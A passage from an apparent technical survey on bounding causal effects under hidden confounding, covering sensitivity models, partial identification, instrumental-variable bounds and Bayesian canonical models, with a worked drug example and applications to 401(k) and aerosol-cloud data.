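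The highest possible mean gives weight Λ to the best outcomes and 1/Λ to the rest. For the weights to average 1, the favoured group must be the top 1/(Λ + 1) of the outcomes. Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *B-Learner*, write the resulting maximum in a form equivalent to

(1/Λ) · (mean outcome of the treated) + (1 − 1/Λ) · (mean of their top 1/(Λ + 1)).

The minimum uses the bottom 1/(Λ + 1) instead.

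In the drug example, half of the patients took the drug, and 60% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. If Λ = 2, the maximum mean of Y(1) among the untreated is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80, because the best third of treated outcomes are all recoveries. The minimum is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30, because the worst third contains no recoveries. Averaging these bounds with the treated half's 60% recovery rate gives an overall mean of Y(1) between 0.45 and 0.70. The same steps give a mean of Y(0) between 0.30 and 0.55. The effect is therefore between 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 and 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

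| Λ | Chance of treatment given the hidden factor | Mean of Y(1) | Mean of Y(0) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.44 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 0.50 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.55 | −0.10 to 0.40 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 0.40 to 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.47 |

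We can be sure of the sign of the effect only if Λ is below 1.5. At 1.5, the records are consistent with a drug that has no effect. Suppose half of the patients will recover whether or not they take the drug, the other half will not, and doctors give the drug to 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Then 60% of the treated and 40% of the untreated recover, as in the records.

The actual hidden factor in the example was severity. Doctors treated 75% of mild cases and 25% of severe ones, so severity shifted the odds of treatment by a factor of 3. A factor of 1.5 is enough in the other story because the hidden factor there completely determines recovery, while severity only moved the recovery rate from 70% to 30%. The model limits how strongly u can influence the treatment, but only the data limit how strongly u can influence the outcome. The ranges are therefore cautious, and most realistic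 confounders would need a larger Λ than the table suggests to reverse a conclusion.

As Λ grows without limit, the ranges approach the assumption-free bounds covered in the next section. These ranges are for the average effect among people with the same x. Computing an interval for one person's effect under hidden confounding requires other tools, such as the conformal methods discussed later.

### Adding the disagreement between networks

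The calculation above assumes that the analyst knows the recovery rates and the propensity score for each x. When x includes many characteristics, a model has to estimate both, and bad estimates can make the range badly wrong. In 2019, Nathan Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou estimated such ranges for CATEs with a kernel method, which averages the outcomes of similar people. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) points out that these ranges become nonsensical for people unlike the training data and give no sign of it. The paper's own method adds the epistemic uncertainty from the previous section.

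It starts by training an ensemble of neural networks to predict the whole distribution of outcomes for each x and treatment, not just the mean, because the range depends on the best and worst outcomes. The predicted distribution is a mixture of several bell curves, since a hidden factor can split people with the same x into groups with different typical outcomes. Another network estimates the propensity score. For a new patient, the method draws outcomes from each network's distribution, sorts them and searches for the cutoff that gives the most extreme mean under the chosen Λ. Each network therefore yields its own lower and upper limit for τ(x). The final interval runs from

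average lower limit − 2 standard deviations to average upper limit + 2 standard deviations,

where the standard deviations measure how much the networks disagree about each limit.

A comparable calculation for the drug study uses the sampling error of each limit. At Λ = 2, the interval is about −0.15 to 0.45 with 1,000 patients and −0.105 to 0.405 with 100,000. The larger sample removes nearly all of the margin due to sampling error, but the range from −0.10 to 0.40 remains because it reflects the possible unmeasured cause. A user who sees only a wide interval can't tell how much of its width comes from each source. Rerunning the method with Λ = 1, which assumes no unmeasured cause, leaves only the disagreement between networks. As a measure of uncertainty, that disagreement also has the weaknesses of ensembles.

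Jesson and colleagues first tested the 2021 method on simulated data with one recorded characteristic and a known amount of hidden confounding. The outcomes were costs, and a policy treated someone only if treatment would lower the cost at every value in the interval. The table gives the squared difference between this policy's average cost and that of the best possible policy, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 50 training sets of 1,000 people.

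| True Λ | Assumed Λ = 1.6 | Assumed Λ = 2.7 | Assumed Λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 2.7 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.5 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

With the correct Λ, the errors were lower than the kernel method's errors of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.52. Underestimating Λ was more harmful than overestimating it. Assuming 1.6 when the true value was 4.5 produced about ten times the error of assuming 4.5 when the true value was 1.6. This asymmetry depends on the simulation, in which leaving people untreated by default did relatively little harm. An excessive Λ could do more harm where withholding treatment is dangerous.

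A second test hid the recorded characteristic inside images of handwritten digits, so the networks had to infer it from the pixels. With the correct Λ, the average cost was between −1.38 and −1.40, close to the ideal of −1.41. One result for an incorrect Λ is −1.98, which is presumably a misprint because it would beat the best possible policy.

The third test used the IHDP benchmark with one characteristic hidden from the models. For each child, the method computed the smallest Λ at which the interval reached zero, and it withheld recommendations first where this value was lowest. Withholding recommendations based on epistemic uncertainty alone moderately reduced the share that were wrong. Using hidden confounding alone also helped, and combining the two gave the lowest error. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty identify different unreliable cases, though the test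 hid only one characteristic, in a benchmark already known to have poor overlap.

### Narrower ranges from the same assumption

A range is valid if it contains every effect that the data and the assumed Λ allow, and sharp if it contains no others. According to Oprescu and colleagues, the 2021 method's ranges are valid but generally not sharp. In the drug example at Λ = 2, its formula gives −0.14 to 0.50, compared with −0.10 to 0.40 from the calculation above. The range is wider because the formula allows hidden factors that are inconsistent with the records. For instance, its highest value for Y(1) corresponds to a population in which about 42% of patients took the drug, when half of them did. The 2021 paper proves that its estimates converge to "tight" bounds, but these are the tightest bounds for a set of possibilities that includes some the records rule out.

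*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that the excess can be unlimited for average effects. In its example, a fair coin decides the treatment, and the outcome equals a characteristic x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With Λ = 2, the mean of Y(1) can lie between −0.27 and 0.27. A popular method from 2019 gives a range at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the standard deviation of x, so the range is more than three times as wide when σ = 3. The older method allows for, among other things, a hidden pattern in which people with positive x have a two-thirds chance of treatment and everyone else has a one-third chance. This contradicts the records, in which both groups received treatment half of the time.

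Dorn and Guo proved that one check is enough to exclude every such contradiction, even though the true treatment probabilities have to agree with the records for every possible function of x. The check uses the quantile of the outcome given x at level Λ/(Λ + 1), which is the cutoff for the favoured group in the derivation above. Estimating this quantile badly makes the range too wide, not too narrow. Their guarantees for finite samples assume a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, so they don't directly cover a yes-or-no outcome such as recovery.

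Sharpness matters most when reporting the Λ at which a conclusion fails. A result looks fragile when its range reaches zero at a small Λ, but a loose method may be the cause. The drug example avoids this problem because its symmetry makes both formulas reach zero at Λ = 1.5.

The B-Learner extends sharp ranges to CATEs. For each person, the first stage estimates the propensity score, the quantile and the reweighted mean outcomes, using models trained on other people's data. It then combines these estimates with the person's own record to compute a corrected value for the upper or lower limit, and a second-stage model predicts that value from x. Because of the correction, the error in the limit depends mainly on the product of the errors in the propensity score and the outcome estimates, so two small errors have little effect. Either stage can use random forests, neural networks or other standard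 models.

In simulations with up to 12,800 people, a B-Learner built from random forests was nearly as accurate as a version given the true first-stage quantities once the sample exceeded a few hundred people. On the IHDP benchmark with a hidden characteristic, a neural B-Learner did only about as well as the 2021 method despite its sharper bounds, with neither using an ensemble. This may be because deferral depends more on the order of the cases than on the exact width of their intervals.

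Oprescu and colleagues also applied the method to real 1991 data on 9,915 Americans to examine whether eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, increases people's financial assets. Earlier analyses often assumed no hidden confounding and found a strong positive effect. At Λ = 1.8, the lower limit was negative for about half of these people, so the data no longer established that eligibility helps them. Whether 1.8 is realistic depends on facts outside the dataset, such as how much people who like to save seek out employers with these plans.

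### Treatments that vary in amount

Drug doses, prices and pollution levels don't divide people into treated and untreated, and the odds of receiving exactly one dose out of a continuum have no useful meaning. Jesson, Solal and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions*, replace the odds with probability densities, which describe how concentrated the recorded doses are around a value t. Their model assumes

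1/Λ ≤ p(t | x) / p(t | y, x) ≤ Λ,

where y is the outcome that the person would have at dose t. The hidden factor here is the potential outcome itself, as it also was in the 2021 paper.

Few experts have an intuition for density ratios, so the 2022 paper converts Λ into a proportion by dividing the width of the range at a given Λ by its width when Λ is unlimited. A result of 0.5 corresponds to assuming that hidden confounders account for half of the variation in outcomes that x and the dose leave unexplained. This proportion is easier to discuss than Λ, but an expert still has to supply it. To include sampling uncertainty, the method retrains the model on many resampled versions of the dataset and takes percentiles of the resulting limits. In simulations with 100,000 cases, the ranges contained the true curves wherever the assumed Λ was large enough. With 1,000 cases, the resampled intervals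 still contained the true curves in the example shown.

The method was mainly applied to clouds. Cloud droplets form around aerosols, which are small airborne particles. More aerosols make the droplets smaller and the clouds brighter, so the clouds reflect more sunlight and cool the Earth. The size of this effect is one of the largest uncertainties in climate projections, and nobody can run a randomised trial of pollution over an ocean. Jesson and colleagues used about 15 years of satellite observations to estimate how aerosols affect a cloud's optical depth, which is roughly its thickness to light. Their ranges were compatible both with the hypothesis that aerosols strongly invigorate clouds and with the hypothesis that they hardly matter. At Λ of about 1.2, the upper limit matched measurements from aircraft. They warn that satellites measure only a proxy for aerosols, and that daily averages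 over areas one degree wide may mix different types of cloud.

*Using uncertainty-aware machine learning models to study aerosol-cloud interactions* (Solal, Gal and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, tried to choose Λ by comparing two regions. Aerosols over the South-East Pacific and the South Atlantic differ in type, size and how readily they absorb water, none of which the dataset records. The researchers assumed no hidden confounding in the Atlantic and increased Λ for the Pacific until its range contained the Atlantic curve, at Λ = 1.07. Of the three climate models they then compared with the Pacific range, only the Canadian model CanESM5 stayed inside it. They concluded that its estimate of the cooling, about half of the warming from greenhouse gases, is probably the closest to the truth.

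The comparison alone doesn't adequately support that conclusion. A confounder that biases both regions in the same way would leave their curves similar, so Λ = 1.07 could be far too small. The two regions may also differ because aerosols have different effects there, not because of confounding. Solal and colleagues accept that a larger Λ could be sensible, though they argue on physical grounds that they have covered the main missing mechanisms. If the right value is larger, the two rejected British models might fit after all.

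*A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (Frauen, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single method, NeuralCSA, for many of these settings. It handles yes-or-no and continuous treatments, effects on several outcomes at once, and other ways of limiting hidden confounding. It learns how intervening on the treatment could shift the distribution of the hidden factors, using two normalizing flows, networks that transform a simple probability distribution into a complicated one through reversible steps. Researchers no longer have to derive a new formula for each problem, but they do have to choose how to limit hidden confounding. Paul Rosenbaum's older sensitivity model, for example, limits the odds ratio between two people with the same x, whereas the marginal model compares one person with the average for that x. In the drug study, patient severity has a strength of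 3 in the marginal model and 9 in Rosenbaum's, so a strength that is modest in one model may be large in the other.

### Choosing Λ

All of these methods depend on a number that the observational data do not contain, however many patients they cover. The clinical framework of Gutman and colleagues also leaves this number to the analyst. They applied the framework to heart failure patients with a new kidney injury, for whom doctors must weigh relieving fluid congestion against keeping enough blood flowing to the organs. Raising the number can turn a recommendation for such a patient into a deferral, even if the patient's data stay the same.

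Any finite Λ also rules out some kinds of confounding. If doctors never gave the drug to severe cases, and the records omitted severity, those patients' odds of treatment would be zero, and no finite factor could turn zero into the positive odds in the records. Analysts can't test the assumption that such confounding is absent, because they can't check overlap across factors they didn't measure.

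One way to choose a value is benchmarking, which Jesse Hsu and Dylan Small proposed in 2013. The analyst removes a recorded characteristic, estimates the propensity score again and notes how much the odds of treatment change. Suppose that removing age from a larger version of the drug study changes nobody's odds by more than a factor of 1.2. A hidden factor no stronger than age would then leave an effect of at least 0.12. Solal and colleagues did something similar for clouds. They removed humidity and found that a Λ of 1.04 was enough to cover the curves with and without it. They say the data couldn't determine which curve was right, and they preferred the one with humidity because of what physicists know about clouds.

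Benchmarking gives Λ a concrete meaning, but it doesn't show that the hidden factor resembles the measured ones. In the drug study, severity was far stronger than the hypothetical age effect. Removing a characteristic can also understate its importance if others contain much the same information, and several weak hidden factors may add up to a strong one. The comparison also depends on how u is defined. Dorn and Guo note that their results still hold if u is the potential outcome itself, but the same confounding can then have a different strength. In the drug study, the strength is 1.5 by that definition and 3 when u is severity, so an analyst who benchmarks one against the other could misjudge it by a factor of two.

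Instead of choosing a value of Λ, analysts can report the value at which the conclusion changes, which is 1.5 for the drug. Readers can then use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether doctors might have had unrecorded reasons that moved a patient's chance of treatment from 50% to 60%. If the hospital doesn't record severity, they clearly might have, and the study shouldn't persuade anyone. Ranking patients by the Λ at which each patient's conclusion changes, as in the IHDP experiment, doesn't require a fixed Λ either, but somebody still has to decide how many recommendations to withhold.

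*Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses a randomised trial to test whether hidden confounding in an observational study exceeds a given strength, and turns the test into a lower limit on that strength. In the drug example, suppose that a trial in the same population puts the effect between −0.05 and 0.05. The observational range doesn't reach 0.05 until Λ is about 1.4, so the confounding must be at least that strong. Even a perfect trial that found an effect of exactly zero would raise the lower limit only to 1.5, half the strength of the confounding by severity.

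Of these approaches, only this one can show from data that an assumed Λ is too small, but it can't show that Λ is large enough. A lower limit of 1 may mean that there is no hidden confounding, that the trial was too small to detect it, or that biases in different groups of patients cancelled out in the average. The comparison also requires a trial whose participants resemble the people in the records, so it may provide no limit for patients whom trials exclude, such as the very old or those with several diseases. Observational studies are often most useful for these patients. A later section examines how such tests perform.

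## Would more data settle the question?

A wide interval may mean that an analyst needs more patients, or that no number of patients would help. The identified set is all the effects that would remain possible under the analyst's assumptions even with unlimited data. If it includes both beneficial and harmful effects, more records of the same kind can't show which action is better.

### Bounds without a limit on confounding

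The methods in the last section assumed a limit Λ on hidden confounding. Charles Manski showed in 1990 what an analyst can conclude without one. As before, the only unknown part of the mean of Y(1) is the average outcome that untreated people would have had with the treatment. With a yes-or-no outcome, that average lies between 0 and 1, so

P(T = 1) · E[Y | T = 1] ≤ E[Y(1)] ≤ P(T = 1) · E[Y | T = 1] + P(T = 0).

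In the drug example, half the patients took the drug and 60% of them recovered, so the mean of Y(1) is between 0.30 and 0.80. By the same steps, the mean of Y(0) is between 0.20 and 0.70. The effect is therefore between −0.40 (0.30 − 0.70) and 0.60 (0.80 − 0.20).

Counting patients gives the same limits. The drug may have harmed the 20% of patients who took it and did not recover, and it might have harmed the 20% who recovered without it if they had taken it. If it harms all of these patients and helps nobody, the effect is −0.40. The remaining 60% either recovered with the drug or did not recover without it, so the drug helps at most 60% of patients and the effect is at most 0.60.

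With 1,000 patients, sampling error widens the range to about −0.43 to 0.63. With 100,000 patients, the range is −0.403 to 0.603, and adding more never makes it narrower than −0.40 to 0.60.

For a yes-or-no outcome, these bounds are always exactly 1 wide, half the width of the −1 to 1 range possible before seeing the data, and they always include zero. Observational records of the treatment and outcome therefore can't establish whether a treatment helps or harms without a further assumption. If the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the bounds are infinitely wide.

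Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, summarises Manski's view that stronger assumptions make a conclusion more informative but less credible. Few practitioners use bounds on causal effects, which Maringgele attributes partly to a lack of accessible software and of studies comparing the available methods.

### How an instrument narrows the bounds

One way to narrow the bounds is to find an instrument, a variable that influences the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome.

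Suppose that the hospital pharmacy has plenty of the drug on half of all days and little on the others, and that chance decides which. Doctors treat 70% of patients on the first kind of day and 30% on the second. The following percentages average to the same totals as before:

| | Took the drug and recovered | Took it, did not recover | Recovered without it | Did not take it, did not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
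| Plenty in stock | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Little in stock | 20% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

Because chance decides the stock, the mean of Y(1) is the same on both kinds of day. Manski's calculation gives a range of 0.40 to 0.70 using the days with plenty in stock, and 0.20 to 0.90 using the others. The mean has to lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.40 and 0.70. Likewise, the mean of Y(0) is between 0.30 and 0.60. The effect is then between −0.20 and 0.40, a range with a width of 0.60 instead of 1.

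That width is the 30% of patients who go without the drug even when it is plentiful, plus the 30% who get it even when it is scarce. The more strongly an instrument affects who gets treated, the narrower the range. If the instrument determined treatment completely, the study would amount to a randomised trial, and the range would shrink to a single value.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the narrowest possible bounds for this setting in the 1990s. Patients can respond to the stock in four ways: they always get the drug, never get it, get it only when there is plenty, or get it only when there is little. They can also respond to the drug in four ways: it cures them, it harms them, they recover regardless, or they don't recover regardless. This makes 16 types of patient. However complicated the hidden factor is, it matters for this question only through the type it gives each patient.

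Each percentage in the table is a sum of the shares of certain types. For example, the 30% who recovered without the drug on days when little was in stock are patients of the types who would not get it on such days and who recover without it. The effect is the share of patients the drug cures minus the share it harms. A computer can find the smallest and largest effect among all combinations of shares that reproduce the recorded percentages.

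For the pharmacy, this again gives −0.20 to 0.40, but the bounds can be narrower than those from Manski's calculation. Saporta (2026), in *Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes*, gives an extreme example in which no untreated person recovers. When the instrument is on, 55% of people take the treatment and all of them recover. When it is off, 45% take it and none of them recovers. Intersecting the ranges as before gives an effect between 0.10 and 0.55. But the same person can't both recover and fail to recover with the treatment, so the 55% and the 45% are different people and together make up the whole population. The treatment cures everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one, so the effect is exactly 0.55.

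Records can show that some instruments are invalid, but they can't prove that an instrument is valid. If the hospital also has fewer nurses on days when the drug is scarce, the drug's stock is linked to recovery through staffing as well as through treatment, and the bounds can exclude the true effect no matter how large the sample is.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

All of these bounds depend on probabilities that an analyst must estimate from a finite sample. A range may therefore include zero because the sample is small or because the identified set itself includes zero. Rahman and colleagues proposed a way to tell these cases apart.

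Their method starts with every distribution of the recorded variables that is compatible with the sample. Together these form a confidence set C, built so that it contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, such as 95%. Each distribution P in C has its own identified set, running from a lower limit ℓ(P) to an upper limit u(P). The method then finds the values that all of these sets share:

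inner region = [highest ℓ(P), lowest u(P)].

The values in at least one of the sets run from the lowest ℓ(P) to the highest u(P). The outer band is the part of this range outside the inner region.

In the drug example without an instrument, both limits depend only on s, the share of patients who either took the drug and did not recover or recovered without it. The identified set is −s to 1 − s. With 1,000 patients and an estimate of 0.40, the 95% interval for s is 0.37 to 0.43. The lower limit is therefore between −0.43 and −0.37, and the upper limit is between 0.57 and 0.63. The inner region is −0.37 to 0.57 with 1,000 patients and grows to −0.397 to 0.597 with 100,000, while the outer band almost disappears.

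The true distribution is probably in C. If it is, every effect in the inner region also belongs to the true identified set, and unlimited data from the same source would not rule that effect out. So if the inner region includes both positive and negative effects, the sign will remain unknown however many samples the analyst collects. This conclusion is correct with probability at least 1 − α. However, more data might eliminate values in the outer band or show that they belong to the identified set.

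The decision rule for comparing one action with the best alternative follows from the four limits:

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| The whole range is above zero | Return the action as the best one |
| The inner region includes values on both sides of zero | Observe new variables, such as an instrument, or run a trial |
| Anything else | Collect more samples of the same variables |

If the whole range is below zero, the action can't be the best one. Collecting more samples is the default because Rahman and colleagues assume it is easier than measuring something new. A recommendation to collect more samples therefore means only that the method hasn't shown them to be futile, and they may still not settle the question.

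### Simulations and family records

The drug calculation takes a few lines, but most causal graphs have no such simple formula, so Rahman and colleagues approximate the four limits with neural networks. They put an interval around each estimated probability, pick a value from each interval, and combine these values into a candidate distribution. For each candidate, they train two causal models to stay close to that distribution, one with the effect as high as possible and the other with it as low as possible. Each recorded variable has its own network, which takes the variable's direct causes as inputs. Variables with a common hidden cause also share a source of random noise. The experiments used about 100 candidate distributions.

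The main simulation has a hidden confounder, two possible instruments and a true effect of 0.236. All variables are yes-or-no. The table compares the inner region with ordinary bounds, which treat the sample frequencies as exact.

| Recorded variables | Samples | Ordinary bounds | Inner region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and outcome | 1,000 | −0.35 to 0.64 | −0.26 to 0.56 |
| The same, plus one instrument | 1,000 | −0.19 to 0.56 | 0.02 to 0.44 |

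Without an instrument, the inner region includes zero, so the method's recommendation is to observe new variables. That is correct, but the calculation was unnecessary, because Manski's bounds for a yes-or-no outcome always include zero. The decomposition is more useful with an instrument or some other assumption that could exclude zero.

With one instrument, the inner region moves just above zero, but this doesn't establish a benefit because the ordinary bounds still reach −0.19. The inner region also lost about half its width, which overstates how much the instrument narrowed the identified set, since the ordinary bounds lost about a quarter of theirs. Part of the difference arises because more probabilities now have to be estimated from the same 1,000 records, which makes the confidence set larger and the intersection smaller.

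Under the rule, the next step was to collect more samples, but the paper added the second instrument instead. That was probably the better choice, because more samples alone would not have established the sign. In a later test with only the first instrument, apparently on the same simulated system, the inner region was −0.16 to 0.52, which includes zero.

With both instruments and 3,000 samples, the full range was −0.08 to 0.52, and the method advised collecting more data. With 8,000 samples, the lower limit was 0.004, and the method correctly recommended the treatment. But with 10,000 samples, the lower limit was −0.02 at the 95% confidence level and 0.02 at the 90% level. Rahman and colleagues note that a user with a fixed sample has to lower the confidence level to reach a decision here. Users should choose the level before seeing the result, because choosing it afterward loses the stated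 guarantee.

Another simulation had two recorded confounders, no hidden ones and a true effect of 0.06. The inner region was empty, as it should be when the effect is identifiable and only sampling error remains. The full range was −0.14 to 0.20 with 1,000 samples and narrowed to between −0.09 and 0.11 with 3,000. An existing neural method that treated the sample frequencies as exact gave a range of 0.018 to 0.025, which excludes the true effect.

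Rahman and colleagues also applied the method to about 92,000 family records to estimate how having more than two children affects whether a mother works. The instrument, which Joshua Angrist and William Evans introduced in the 1990s, is whether the first two children have the same sex. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child, and the sex of each child is close to random.

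Without the instrument, the researchers compared the share of mothers who would work if all had more than two children with the share who actually worked. The inner region for the hypothetical share was 0.20 to 0.87 with 1,000 records and 0.14 to 0.87 with all the records, and it contained the actual share both times. The outer band's total width shrank from 0.16 to 0.04, so almost all the remaining uncertainty was identification uncertainty.

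For the effect itself, the inner region was −0.57 to 0.36 with all 92,000 records and no instrument, and −0.33 to 0.22, a width of 0.55, with the instrument and only 2,000 records. The paper presents the narrowing as a benefit of the instrument, but a smaller sample also shrinks the inner region. In the pharmacy example, the identified set was 0.60 wide because the stock changed the treatment of 40% of patients. If having two children of the same sex leads some parents to have a third and deters nobody, an identified set 0.55 wide would mean that this changed the decision of 45% of families. That is implausible, so the small sample probably explains much of the narrowing.

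Angrist and Evans estimated that having more than two children reduces the probability of paid work by 12 percentage points. Rahman and colleagues say their bounds also suggest a negative effect, but the bounds include zero and positive values up to 0.22. The earlier estimate is more precise because it needs stronger assumptions. It applies only to families whose decision the instrument changed, and extending it to everyone requires assuming a similar effect in other families.

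### How the method can wrongly call more data futile

The guarantee requires intersecting the identified sets of every distribution in C, but the neural version intersects only about 100 of them. Leaving out sets can only enlarge the intersection, so the inner region can be too wide.

Suppose the highest lower limit across all compatible distributions is 0.03, but the highest among the 100 candidates is −0.01. The computed inner region then includes zero, so an analyst following the method would stop collecting samples, even though more samples might have shown that the treatment helps. An incomplete search also makes the full range too narrow, so the analyst can end up acting too early.

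One hundred candidates are very few. With two instruments, a treatment and an outcome, all yes-or-no variables, a distribution has 15 separate probabilities, and trying just three values for each would give more than 14 million combinations. The extreme limits tend to occur when several probabilities are at the ends of their intervals at once, and a random selection seldom includes such a combination. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss the true distribution. They prove that the error is small for a simple graph if the candidates cover C finely enough, but they don't show that 100 candidates do so in their experiments.

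Other approximations make the inner region too narrow. The intervals around the probabilities are deliberately wide, which enlarges C and shrinks the intersection. The networks may also fail to find the most extreme effects for a candidate, which makes its identified set look too narrow. Both make the method slower to recommend new variables. Because some approximations widen the inner region and others narrow it, a user can't tell from the output whether it is too wide or too narrow.

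A small identified set is also hard to detect. In the paper's formula, the sample size that guarantees a non-empty inner region is inversely proportional to the square of the set's width, so a set half as wide needs four times as many samples.

Another difficulty is that C may contain distributions that the assumed graph rules out. Such a distribution has no identified set, so in exact arithmetic the intersection is empty. For instruments, the method discards these distributions by checking known inequalities. How to do this for other graphs with hidden causes is an open problem.

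The method requires discrete variables, and in practice the confidence set is easy to build only for yes-or-no variables. An analyst would have to divide age or blood pressure into categories, which can leave confounding within each category. The number of combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 18 yes-or-no variables, the researchers dropped the rarest combinations, and evaluating 100 to 200 candidates still took six to seven hours on workstations with two graphics cards each.

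The causal graph must also be correct. Rahman and colleagues tested graphs with false arrows from an instrument to the outcome. The false arrows widened the bounds, which still contained the correct ones. Omitting a real arrow is more dangerous, because the analyst may then use an invalid instrument and get a range that is narrow but wrong. Rahman and colleagues warn about omitted arrows, but their experiment doesn't include one.

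For a problem as small as the drug example, an analyst can use exact formulas instead of the neural search. For larger problems, a finding that more data would not help is worth checking with more candidates before anyone pays to measure a new variable or run a trial.

### A Bayesian alternative

An analyst can also put a prior on the unknown parts of the causal model and sample from the posterior. This is hard because a hidden factor could be anything, from one gene to a combination of income, diet and stress. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) proved that the analyst does not have to model all these possibilities when the recorded variables have finitely many values. For any causal graph, a model whose hidden variables also have finitely many states can reproduce every distribution of actual and hypothetical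 outcomes that a more complicated model could produce. They call such models canonical causal models. Balke and Pearl's 16 types are the canonical model for an instrument.

Finding exact bounds with a canonical model can take exponentially long, so Zhang and colleagues sample instead. Their procedure starts with a prior over the shares of the types, then repeats these steps:

1. Assign each person at random to one of the types compatible with their record, using the current shares as probabilities.
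2. Count the people of each type and draw new shares from the posterior that these counts imply.
3. Compute the effect from the new shares.

After many rounds of sampling, the computed effects approximate the posterior. For example, a treated patient who recovered may be someone the drug cured or someone who would have recovered anyway. The samples include both possibilities, and no amount of data can distinguish between them without further assumptions.

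If the prior allows every effect, an interval containing the whole posterior converges to the exact bounds as the sample grows. In one test, Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of people who would have a good outcome only with the treatment. With 1,000 samples, the interval matched the known bounds of 0 to 0.68, and the true share was 0.19. In another test, where the effect was identifiable, the posterior from 10,000 samples concentrated at the true value.

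Another test used data from the International Stroke Trial, with some patients removed so that the treatment was no longer random. The goal was to estimate the average health score, on a scale from 0 to 3, if everyone received only aspirin. The true value was 1.34. The method's interval was 0.44 to 2.32, while Manski's bounds with sampling error were 0.31 to 2.87. The method can also combine observational and experimental data, which most earlier bounds could not do for arbitrary graphs.

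These "100%" intervals come from at least 4,000 posterior draws, so they can miss effects to which the posterior gives little probability. The paper guarantees that, with 95% probability, they contain at least the central 95% of the posterior. This limitation matters because the data don't determine the posterior's shape inside the identified set, where it depends on the prior.

The drug example without an instrument shows how much this matters. There are eight types, since each patient either took the drug or did not and responds to it in one of four ways. Suppose the prior treats all combinations of their shares as equally plausible. With unlimited data, the posterior effect is

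0.30a + 0.30b − 0.20c − 0.20d.

Here a is the fraction of recovered drug-takers whom the drug cured, and b is the fraction of unrecovered non-takers whom it would have cured. c is the fraction of unrecovered drug-takers whom it harmed, and d is the fraction of recovered non-takers whom it would have harmed. The records contain no information about these four fractions, so each keeps its uniform prior between 0 and 1.

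The effect can still be anywhere from −0.40 to 0.60, but its posterior mean is 0.10 and its 95% credible interval is −0.18 to 0.38. The posterior probability that the drug helps is 74%, up from 50% before any data, although the drug has no effect. The increase came from using the records to determine the sizes of the four groups, and everything else in the result came from the prior.

A stronger prior makes the problem worse. The uniform prior gives each type a weight of 1. Raising the weight to 20 makes each of the four fractions likely to be near one-half, and the 95% interval becomes about 0.02 to 0.18. This interval excludes the true effect of zero, and more data would not correct it.

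Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, established the general result for highest-posterior-density sets, the smallest sets with a given posterior probability. In large samples, these sets exclude parts of the estimated identified set, whereas frequentist confidence sets extend beyond its boundaries. A 95% credible set can therefore have zero coverage for some effects that the data can't rule out. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that the posterior density falls to zero exponentially fast outside the identified region but remains positive inside it.

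A credible interval misleads readers who take it for the identified set, the range of effects that the data allow. One remedy is to compute a posterior for the two ends of that set, which the data determine. With 1,000 patients, the analyst would report a lower end of about −0.40 and an upper end of about 0.60, each with a margin of 0.03. Readers could then compare this range with the credible interval to see how much of the interval's precision comes from the prior. The credible interval's width alone doesn't show whether more patients would help, because it mixes sampling and identification uncertainty. A later section covers pretrained networks that output bounds directly.

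Saporta extended posterior sampling to some continuous outcomes. The method requires the treatment, and every variable linked to it through hidden common causes, to take finitely many values. It models these variables with canonical types and the others, which may be continuous, with an ordinary statistical model. It can also produce a region for several outcomes together, whereas bounds from optimisation usually cover one at a time.

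The restriction excludes the common case in which unrecorded severity influences both the choice of drug and a patient's exact blood pressure. The treatment and outcome then share a hidden cause, which the method doesn't allow for a continuous outcome. The method applies when blood pressure depends on the drug only through discrete variables and shares no hidden cause with the treatment or those variables.

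Saporta tested the method on two simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. The first was the extreme example above, with a tiny amount of continuous noise added to the outcome. Most of the posterior was near the true effect of 0.55, but this effect is identifiable, so the test shows little about priors that the data can't correct. In the second, the mean outcome under one treatment was not identifiable. Its 95% interval, 0.81 to 1.20, contained the true mean of about 1.00. One such interval is almost no evidence about coverage, especially for true values near the ends of the identified set.

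## What if the causal graph is uncertain?

The bounds in the last section assume that the analyst's causal graph is correct. Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* that experts are more likely to debate individual arrows than to agree on a whole graph. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph whose arrows never form a loop.) An analyst can instead learn a graph from the data and use it to estimate an effect, but the usual interval around that estimate ignores the possibility that the graph is wrong.

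### From a graph to an estimate

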